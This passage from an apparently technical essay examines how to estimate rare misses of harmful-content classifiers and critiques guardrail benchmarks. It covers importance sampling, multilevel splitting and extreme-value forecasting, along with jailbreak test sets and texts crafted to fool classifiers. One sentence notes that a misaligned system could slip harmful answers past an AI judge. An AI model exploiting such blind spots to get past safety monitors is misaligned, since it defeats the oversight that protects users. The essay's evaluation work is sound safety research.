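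Reviewing the apparent misses takes little work. In the example with 2% prevalence, an expert could remove the whole error of 4.7% by rereading only 98 texts. But a reviewer who sees only apparent misses can make corrections only in the classifier's favour. Mixing the misses with catches, without telling the reviewer which is which, guards against leniency. To find the misses that the labellers overlooked, reviewers have to recheck texts that the classifier let through and the labellers marked harmless. These misses are so rare that finding them takes a very large sample.

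### Paraphrases and synthetic texts

Real harmful texts are scarce, and paraphrasing them can't fully make up the shortfall, because the formula 3/n assumes independent texts and a classifier that misses a text will often miss its paraphrases as well. A language model can quickly turn 30,000 harmful texts into the required 300,000 by writing nine paraphrases of each, but the formula doesn't justify using n = 300,000 for that set.

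An original and its paraphrases form a family, and c is the average number of misses in families that have at least one. For a given overall miss rate, a larger c means the misses fall in fewer families, so a test is more likely to have none by chance. If the families are independent of each other, a test with no misses has an effective sample size of n/c, where n is the number of texts. The 300,000 texts count in full if c is 1. If c is 5, they count as 60,000, and the upper bound on the miss rate is one in 20,000. If each family passes or fails as a whole, c is 10 and the paraphrases add nothing to the effective sample size.

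A test with no misses gives no information about c, because there are no misses to clump. The tester must assume a value for c or, to be safe, count only the 30,000 originals. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study the same problem for software tests run in sequence. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that it fails if the previous one did. If the second is 0.8, failures come in runs of five on average, and the tester needs about five times as many passing tests for the same bound.

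Paraphrases don't reliably keep their labels either. Labellers marked as injurious 46% of the training texts that Redwood's contractors wrote to fool the classifier, but only 21% of the automatic paraphrases of such texts. Part of the drop is probably due to selection, since the team kept only paraphrases that the classifier let through. Still, copying the labels from the originals would have caused many non-injurious paraphrases to be counted as misses.

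Texts that a language model writes from scratch raise a further problem, because there are no originals to count. Ziegler and colleagues tried training a language model to write texts on which their classifiers failed, but its output had little variety. Greater variety would not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. If a classifier missed none of 300,000 varied synthetic texts, the result would support a bound on its miss rate for texts from that generator, but users may write quite differently.

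### The limits of testing

Engineers had much the same argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s, with stricter targets. Butler and Finelli consider a flight control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They conclude that testing can't establish reliability at this level.

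Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A text classifier nearly fits this exception, since a computer can run one on 300,000 texts in hours. But they add that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For a text classifier, this means labelling the texts, which accounts for nearly all of the cost.

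Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence, such as formal proofs or the developer's record, could make up for a short test, and found that each kind adds only modest confidence. For example, if a development method has produced five sufficiently reliable systems in five attempts, an observer with no prior knowledge of the method's success rate should give the sixth a 6/7 chance of being reliable too, which leaves about a 14% chance that it isn't.

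For a system that acts on demand, a few thousand clean tests are enough to demonstrate safety integrity level 2. Some readers have nonetheless taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed ceiling on what testing can show. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, a message to a system safety mailing list, replied to a correspondent who wrongly believed that the paper ruled out statistical evidence for levels 2 to 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing even at level 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

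Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set any numerical limit, although others had credited them with limits of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test oracle, which is whatever decides if each answer was correct. For a harmful-content classifier, the oracle is a person with a definition of harm, and is much less trustworthy than the oracle for most software.

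Another reply concerns what the tester believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire in later calculations, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The three barriers in the previous section are an example. Someone with no prior knowledge who sees no failures in n cases should expect a failure rate of about 1/n, while the 95% bound is 3/n. Multiplying three such bounds overstates the combined failure rate 27-fold, even if the barriers fail independently, and might lead an operator to reject a good system.

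*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes a more cautious approach, using self-driving cars as its example. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited prior belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with it. For a text classifier, an assessor who is 90% sure in advance that the miss rate is at most one in a million would need about 83,000 harmful texts, all correctly flagged, to become 95% sure that it is below one in 100,000. This is less than a third of the number needed without the prior belief.

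With a prior confidence of 50%, however, the same assessor needs about 327,000, which is more than the zero-miss test requires. Almost all of the saving comes from the assessor's prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only where those beliefs have a scientific foundation, and it is hard to see what foundation could support 90% confidence in a rate of one in a million when no one has measured a rate close to that.

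## Estimating rare misses from fewer labels

In random sampling, nearly all labels go to harmless texts that the classifier correctly let through. Ecologists, physicists and structural engineers have long used methods that estimate rare events from far fewer observations, and since 2024 researchers have adapted several of them to language models. Each method replaces some labels with an assumption about texts that nobody has read.

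### Sampling by score

A text that scores just under the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scores near zero. A tester can therefore sort the passed texts into groups by score and label a random sample from each group, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If group h contains N_h texts, and k_h of the n_h labelled ones turn out to be harmful, then

estimated misses = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h.

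Suppose a filter has let 10 million texts through. Of these, 100,000 scored just under the threshold, and 1 in 200 of them is harmful. Among the other 9.9 million, only 1 in a million is harmful. The tester knows neither rate and labels 10,000 texts from each group. A typical result looks like this:

| Group | Texts | True misses | Harmful texts in the sample | 95% range for misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
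| Just under the threshold | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | about 370 to 660 |
| All lower scores | 9.9 million | about 10 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

The estimate for the first group is good. If the tester had instead drawn all 20,000 texts at random from the 10 million, the sample would have contained about one harmful text. A tester who found exactly one could conclude only that the total was between 13 and 2,800.

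The estimate for the second group is nearly useless. With no harmful texts among the 10,000 sampled, the zero-miss bound of 3/n is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 texts across the group, when the true number is 10. Lowering that bound to 100 texts would take about 297,000 labels. There is also a 1% chance that the sample includes one of the ten harmful texts, which would raise the estimate for the group from zero to 990 because each sampled text represents 990 texts. The method is right on average, but every possible estimate for this group is far from the true number.

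Stratified sampling works well if the misses cluster just below the threshold, but badly if the classifier is confident that they are harmless. A threat written in slang that the classifier has never seen may score 0.01, the same as a recipe. Classifiers that reason before answering are probably the worst case. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves few texts near the threshold to sample.

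At a target of one in 100,000, which allows the example service a tenth of a miss per day, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how the tester treats the low-scoring texts. Assuming that they contain no misses saves nearly all of the labels, but checking that assumption takes about 300 million labels, as many as random sampling.

### Capture-recapture

A second detector can look for misses that the first one scored low. The arithmetic comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches n₁ fish, marks them and puts them back. Later the ecologist catches n₂ fish and finds that m of them have marks. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the share of marked fish in the second catch should match their share in the lake:

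m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For harmful texts, the two catches come from two detectors that screen the same traffic. People check everything that either detector flags and keep only the harmful texts. Detector A, the one under test, found n₁ of these, detector B found n₂, and both found m. The formula estimates N, the number of harmful texts in the traffic, including those that neither detector found. A's estimated miss rate is then 1 − n₁/N, which equals 1 − m/n₂, the share of B's finds that A missed.

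In the first case below, detector A finds 90% of harmful texts, detector B finds 80%, and their misses are independent. In the second, each detector has the same recall as in the first case on 9,000 of the texts, but the other 1,000 use a code that neither can read.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts in the traffic | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Found by A (n₁) | 9,000 | 8,100 |
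| Found by B (n₂) | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Found by both (m) | 7,200 | 6,480 |
| Estimated harmful texts (N) | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| A's estimated miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| A's true miss rate | 10% | 19% |

The estimate in the second case leaves out exactly the 1,000 coded texts, and the tester cannot tell this from the counts. More generally, suppose A finds a share a of the harmful texts, B finds a share b, and both find a share ab + c. The formula then gives N × ab/(ab + c) instead of N. If the same texts tend to be hard for both detectors, c is positive and the estimate is too low.

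When the detectors are good, the formula can greatly underestimate the number of texts that both miss. Suppose each misses 1% of 10,000 harmful texts, and B also misses half of the texts that A misses. Then n₁ and n₂ are 9,900, m is 9,850, and the formula gives 0.25 as the number missed by both, when the true number is 50.

Two text classifiers are unlikely to make independent errors. The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that developing programs separately does not ensure that they fail independently, and many classifiers also learn from the same public datasets. A tester can pick detectors that work differently, such as an activation probe and user reports. A third detector helps show how much each pair overlaps, but the counts still omit any text that all three miss.

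The method saves labels because people check only what the detectors flag. To support a bound of one in 100,000, B must find 300,000 harmful texts, and A must have caught every one. If 9% of B's flags are correct, as in the example service, people must check about 3.3 million texts instead of 300 million. But the bound covers only the kinds of harmful text that B can find.

### Importance sampling

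Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of an outcome x in the situation of interest, and let h(x) be 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 if not. The tester draws outcomes from another source, q, which produces harmful ones more often. Since

Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

the tester can average h(x) over k draws from q, weighting each draw by p(x)/q(x), and still estimate the probability of harm under p. The average is correct provided that q can produce every harmful outcome that p can.

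Angell and colleagues use this to estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a given question. Their q, the "proposal model", is an unsafe version of the same chatbot. To make it, they average the chatbot's internal activations over unsafe examples, subtract the average over safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations as the chatbot writes. A larger multiple produces more harmful answers, but the original chatbot may almost never give those answers. They therefore also blend the two models' predictions at each token (a word or piece of a word), or let the unsafe model write the opening and the original write the rest. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the multiple, the blend and the switching point.

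Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. If the two models otherwise give much the same harmful answers, each harmful answer gets a weight of about 1/5,000. In 500 draws, the unsafe version gives about 250 harmful answers, and the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 95%.

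In their experiments, the method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and it could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weak for very low probabilities because direct sampling used 10,000 answers per question, so an event with a probability of one in 10,000 had a 37% chance of never occurring. The researchers also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. About one in ten questions with a true probability of one in 100,000 would stay in the comparison, and their direct estimates would be at least ten times too high. The researchers report far smaller estimates too, including one of 5 in a trillion, that no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

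Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Even an accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and a useful overall rate has to average over the wordings people actually use.

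A classifier's misses depend on which texts it receives, so the closer parallel is a method that varies the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random inputs from eight artificial sources, such as strings of Python tokens, and estimated how often a small model would pick a given token as the next token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to the compute of 65,536 model runs. Their importance sampling used the model's gradients, which measure how changing each input token would affect the output, to sample more often from inputs that made the chosen token more likely. It beat direct sampling and methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values.

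The method fails when no such input turns up, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output. Searching for such an input is hopeless, but treating the outputs as random gives the probability. The method can also fail less visibly. If q often produces one kind of harmful text but hardly ever produces another, most estimates will look stable and leave out the second kind.

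The method is also hard to use on real traffic because the weight p(x)/q(x) requires the probability that a user would write exactly the text x, which nobody knows. Wu and Hilton could compute it because they had defined the sources themselves. If an operator substitutes a language model for the users, the estimate has the same weakness as a test on synthetic texts.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let s be a score that measures how close an outcome is to the event, and let the event happen when s reaches τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

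P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

A tester can estimate the probability of a one-in-100,000 event by splitting it into five steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. For example, the tester starts with 1,000 random cases, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and sets the first level at the lowest score among them. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 to produce 900 new cases, rejecting any change that would take a case below that level. The 100 highest-scoring cases among the combined 1,000 set the second level, and the process repeats. Five steps take 4,600 runs, while 4,600 direct samples would have less than a 5% chance of containing the event.

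*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chatbots accessible only through prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, uses a small second model's vocabulary to turn a list of 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. A small change to the numbers changes the prompt. The rare events are answers longer than a set length, usually 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

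In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens, a tenth of those exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of those exceeded 8,118. Of the answers above 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate, from 3,700 answers, that about one in 3,000 reaches 20,000 tokens.

The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, and their smallest estimates were around one in 4,000. Nobody has shown that the method still works at one in 100,000, although adding further levels would take little extra work.

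The result also depends heavily on where the prompts come from. When Nemotron Nano 9B supplied the vocabulary for its own test, 54.5% of the prompts produced an over-long answer, compared with 0.93% when a small Qwen model supplied it. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates for real users.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on Wu and Hilton's small models, for which much smaller probabilities are known. They change the model's internal activations just before it picks the next token, rather than changing the input text. The score is the margin by which the chosen token leads its strongest rival, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. They draw the new activations from a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, which they fitted to real activations. The estimate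 is therefore only as good as the fit, and some of the new activations may not correspond to any possible text.

Their paper is as much about how to grade such estimates. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty called the Itakura-Saito loss. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using the true values to adjust each method's estimates, but a tester in real use would not have those values. Parulekar and Liu instead use a family of penalties that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

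The best method depends on how the errors are weighted. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method did better. It cuts each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent. This makes its estimates systematically too high, so an operator who is worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer it.

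The reference probabilities were themselves estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs per source. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of roughly 48%. For events with a probability of one in 100,000, the reference is very precise. The models had at most four layers and the event was a single token, so the test was very different from a commercial classifier misreading a paragraph. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety.

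To apply splitting to a classifier, a tester would start with harmful texts and alter them step by step until their scores fell below the threshold. The altered texts may no longer be harmful, as happened with most of the automatic paraphrases in Redwood's experiment, so someone or something has to check every text at every level. Tied scores are another problem. If a classifier gives 900 of 1,000 harmful texts a score of exactly 1.00, the tester can easily pick the 100 lowest-scoring texts. But if it gives 990 of them that score, the tester has to choose 90 of the tied texts arbitrarily, and the levels stop advancing. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. In one of their settings, the first two levels were the same, and they reported no probability.

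### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The last method observes no failures at all and predicts them from the near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 questions to a chatbot will be when a tester can afford only 1,000. For each question they measure p, the probability that the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

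log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of questions that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

The line means that the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The first two rows below are hypothetical measurements. Between them, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and repeatedly multiplying by the same factor of two thirds gives the other rows.

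| One question in … | has a chance of a harmful answer of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% did. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, apparently because ordinary cases are a poor guide to extreme ones.

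These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the sample always came from the same source as the questions it was used to predict. Most also measured harm by the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Their predictions of when the worst request would succeed more often than not were correct in 75% of cases.

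A tester could try the same method with a classifier. If the classifier caught all 3,000 harmful texts in a test set, the tester would fit a line to the ten lowest scores and use it to estimate how often a score should fall below the threshold. Going from 3,000 texts to 300,000 is a hundredfold extrapolation, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested for chatbots. But if the estimate can be off by a factor of ten either way, a forecast of one miss in 100,000 means the true rate could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

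The larger risk is that the harmful texts the classifier misses differ in kind from the ones it nearly misses. Suppose one harmful text in 10,000 is in a language the classifier can't read, and all of these get through. They alone would put the miss rate at ten times the target. A sample of 3,000 harmful texts has a 74% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten lowest scores carry no information about them. Attackers make this worse because they look for kinds of text that no earlier sample contained.

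### The judge problem

The experiments on language models estimate how often a model produces a certain output, and each needs a rule to recognise that output. For Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Eshra and colleagues, the rule concerns a token, a length or a count of repeated phrases, so a computer can apply it exactly. Harm can't be checked this way, so Angell and colleagues use a judge, a language model trained to score answers from 0 to 1, and count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Their method estimates the probability that the judge calls an answer harmful, which may differ from the probability that the answer is harmful. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce that difference. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a misaligned system could be good enough to get harmful answers past one.

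Estimating a classifier's misses depends far more on the judge's accuracy, because the judge has to be right precisely where the classifier is wrong. A classifier that acts as its own judge will have a measured miss rate of zero. A judge that shares the classifier's training data or underlying model may find few of its misses.

In the example service, the classifier misses 100 of 10,000 harmful texts. Suppose a slower and more expensive model judges everything the classifier let through, recognises 40 of the 100 misses, and wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 of the harmless texts harmful. It flags 9,930 texts. People can read all of them for about $3,300 at Redwood's price per label and remove the 9,890 false alarms. The 40 confirmed misses give the tester a miss rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 1%. The other 60 go uncounted, just like misses that human labellers overlook. A judge's recall on ordinary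 harmful texts is a poor guide to how many misses it will recognise, because the classifier has already caught the easy ones.

Human readers can correct the judge's false alarms only if there are few enough to read. Importance sampling and splitting run the judge on every text they generate, and they steer towards texts that the judge labels harmful and the classifier labels harmless. Some of these will be real misses, and others will be harmless texts that the judge mislabels. At a miss rate of one in 100,000, the judge's mistakes could outnumber the real misses, as label errors can in an ordinary test set.

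The better judge usually costs too much to use as the classifier on all traffic. These methods are most useful in that situation, because a few thousand expensive judgements are enough to estimate how a cheap classifier compares with the judge. They can't be used to estimate how either compares with the truth. In the example, the 60 uncounted misses are among about 9.9 million texts that both models passed, and a random check of 10,000 of those texts would very probably find none of the misses.

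## What standard benchmarks of harmful-content classifiers measure

Most published claims about harmful-content classifiers are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled texts. A developer runs a classifier on the texts and compares its decisions with the labels. Anyone can run other classifiers on the same texts, so buyers and researchers use benchmarks to compare products. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating these models. The test sets differ widely.

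### How the test sets are built

ToxicChat contains messages that real users typed into a public chatbot. WildGuardTest mixes plain requests with adversarial ones, written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The OpenAI Moderation set contains short texts that people labelled for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. BeaverTails pairs questions with chatbots' answers and has 14 categories of harm. HarmBench, originally a test of chatbots, has 400 harmful tasks that a safe chatbot should refuse.

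Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, object to using HarmBench and similar sets on classifiers. These sets typically use prompts optimised against a particular chatbot, so a classifier's score partly depends on which chatbot was targeted. They built their own benchmark, with 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless prompts. In most categories they wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from existing sets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt. They left out borderline cases, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the texts a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

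*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on machine labels. Three language models voted on whether each text was unsafe, and people reviewed a text only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its vote. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) merged parts of four existing datasets into a benchmark of 79,331 texts.

The last column below gives the upper confidence bound for a classifier that catches every harmful text in the set.

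| Test set | Harmful texts | Share harmful | Source of labels | Usual headline score | Miss rate a perfect result could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 754 | 44% | People | F1 | 1 in 250 |
| ToxicChat | 362 | 13% | People | F1 | 1 in 120 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 31% | People | F1 | 1 in 170 |
| HarmBench, responses | 273 | 45% | People | F1 | 1 in 92 |
| BeaverTails | 1,733 | 57% | People | F1 | 1 in 580 |
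| BELLS-O, prompts | 1,100 | 79% | Two of its authors | Recall and false alarm rate | 1 in 370 |
| TRACE, prompts | about 1,140 | 57% | Three language models | F1 | 1 in 380 |
| Merged set of Harsh and colleagues | 43,393 | 55% | Mostly an automatic scorer | Recall | 1 in 14,000 |

The first five rows describe the versions that Chegini and colleagues used, and the counts are consistent with the accuracy, recall and false alarm rates they report. Showing a miss rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 harmful texts, and the largest set has about a seventh of that number.

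Some test sets also contain fewer distinct prompts than their size suggests. BELLS-O's separate collection of 6,406 jailbreaks consists of 720 prompts disguised in different ways, and only 620 of those prompts are harmful. If a classifier that misses one version of a prompt tends to miss the others, a perfect score on the whole collection might show only that its miss rate is below one in 210.

Developers' own tests can be even smaller. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a miss rate of 1.63%, one of the lowest published, based on 6 misses among 369 harmful texts. The upper confidence bound on that rate is about 3.2%. The texts also came from the domain the classifier was built for.

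### What the labels record

In the merged set, 31,583 of the 43,393 harmful texts (73%) come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Harsh and colleagues labeled these texts using existing scores from Perspective API, an older automatic toxicity classifier, and counted a text as harmful if its highest relevant score was above 0.5. A "miss" on one of these texts therefore means that the tested classifier's label differs from the one based on Perspective API's scores.

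The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off for marking a text harmful affects measured recall far more than the size of the sample does. With 43,393 harmful texts, the sampling error in a classifier's recall is less than half a percentage point either way. But raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the recall of Qwen3Guard's 4B version from 71.2% to 92.3%, because the texts still marked harmful were more blatant. The treatment of Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label mattered even more. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which gave Qwen3Guard the highest recall of the 14 models, at 84.0%. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have come tenth, with a recall of 46.8%.

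Another problem is that some benchmarks take their harmful and harmless texts from different sources. A classifier can then score well partly by telling the sources apart, which isn't useful in practice. TRACE takes its harmful prompts from S-Eval, a set of attacks on chatbots, and its harmless ones from WildChat. In the merged set, all the harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the other three sources supply only harmful ones. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their evaluation.

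Developers may also have trained a classifier on data from the same source as the benchmark. *Safety-Flag* (2026) marks the classifiers it scored on a benchmark from their training data, a practice other papers should adopt.

### How well classifiers score

The BELLS project tested products on the market in early 2025, alongside general-purpose chatbots that its researchers simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, from a French AI safety organisation, gives recall with 95% intervals:

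| System | Plain harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% (79.8 to 93.4) | 86.8% (82.4 to 91.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% (65.4 to 91.8) | 89.6% (83.5 to 95.7) |
| NeMo | 86.2% (79.0 to 93.4) | 79.5% (75.8 to 83.1) |
| Lakera | 66.5% (57.2 to 75.7) | 77.8% (74.7 to 80.9) |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% (0 to 0.5) | 79.9% (73.6 to 86.3) |

GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of plain harmless prompts (0.7 to 2.2). LLM Guard also flagged 80% of harmless prompts in jailbreaks, which explains its odd results. It was apparently detecting the jailbreak and ignoring the content of the prompt. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) concluded that none of the five commercial systems was good enough for high-stakes use, and recommended building filters on strong general-purpose models.

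That recommendation was soon outdated. In BELLS-O, which covers 33 systems from 17 developers, the best specialised classifiers and the best general-purpose models both caught between 93% and 96% of harmful texts, with similarly low false alarm rates. Specialised classifiers were also about five times as fast. General-purpose models did better on jailbreaks, with higher median recall on three of four datasets.

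Other recent results are mostly worse. A small classifier of users' prompts missed 9.5% of harmful texts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, according to its developers' own figures in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). The table lists these figures alongside results from Safety-Flag and from Harsh and colleagues.

| Classifier | Tested by | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | *HaloGuard 2.0* | 9.5% | 4.3% |
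| WildGuard | *Safety-Flag* | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | *Safety-Flag* | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | *Safety-Flag* | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | Harsh and colleagues | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety | Harsh and colleagues | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Harsh and colleagues | 66.7% | 11.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Harsh and colleagues | 75.1% | 7.2% |

The last four false alarm rates follow from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues report. These rates are less certain than the miss rates because the paper's confusion matrices don't match its precision figures and imply higher false alarm rates for most models, such as 39% for Nemotron. The main results have no confidence intervals, but with this many texts the sampling error is tiny compared with the effect of the labels.

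Even the best of these results, a miss rate of about 4% in BELLS-O, is 4,000 times the target of one in 100,000. Some of the recorded misses are probably label errors.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard show that a score may mean little outside the test that produced it. On the merged set, the model seems far too lenient, missing three in four harmful texts. *Exstill* (2026), a chip paper that also tests several guards, reports that the same model flagged 90.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, which resemble harmful ones. The texts in the two tests were very different, and the testers may well have given the model different definitions of harm, since it applies whatever written policy the operator supplies.

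### A better F1 score with more misses

F1 weighs a miss and a false alarm equally:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms).

A classifier can therefore improve its F1 score while missing more harmful texts, if it avoids enough false alarms. The top two models in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues are an example.

| | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Nemotron Safety |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 75.6% | 76.1% |
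| Recall | 84.0% | 77.3% |
| Misses | about 6,960 | about 9,870 |
| False alarms | about 16,500 | about 11,200 |

Nemotron has the better F1 score but lets through 42% more harmful texts. It is the better choice for an operator who cares equally about misses and false alarms. An operator who wants a very low miss rate would choose the wrong model from a leaderboard that lists only F1.

The same F1 score is compatible with a wide range of miss rates. PolyGuard's 8B model had the best F1 score on TRACE's prompts, 91.2%. With about 1,140 harmful prompts and 860 harmless ones, a classifier could get that score with no misses and 220 false alarms, or with 184 misses (a miss rate of 16%) and no false alarms.

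Harsh and colleagues rank models by recall because they consider misses worse than false alarms. But a program that flagged every text in their benchmark would come first in that ranking. Because more than half of the texts are harmful, it would also get an F1 score of 70.7%, higher than eight of the fourteen real classifiers. Test sets that contain only attacks have the same weakness, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) rightly warns that its scores on such sets do not measure over-blocking. A classifier can also get a low false alarm rate by flagging almost nothing, so *BabelSafe* (2026) highlights low false alarm rates only for models with at least 50% recall.

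The high share of harmful texts in benchmarks also inflates precision. HaloGuard's 0.8B classifier had a precision of 91.8% on its benchmarks, but with the same miss and false alarm rates, its precision would be 2.1% on traffic where one text in 1,000 is harmful.

AUROC can mislead in a similar way. Chegini and colleagues tested a classifier with and without written reasoning on AegisSafetyTest, another set of labelled prompts. Its AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.935 against 0.926), but at a false alarm rate of 5% it also missed more of the harmful prompts without reasoning (38.4% against 26.3%).

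### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

Chegini and colleagues at Apple ran one of the few studies that test classifiers at the thresholds operators need. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning, then tested it on nine datasets, including most of those in the first table. They also tested five general-purpose language models and three reasoning models without further training. Each model either wrote out its reasoning before its verdict or gave the verdict immediately. The score was the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

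For the trained classifier, the average recall across the nine sets was:

| Limit on false alarms | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

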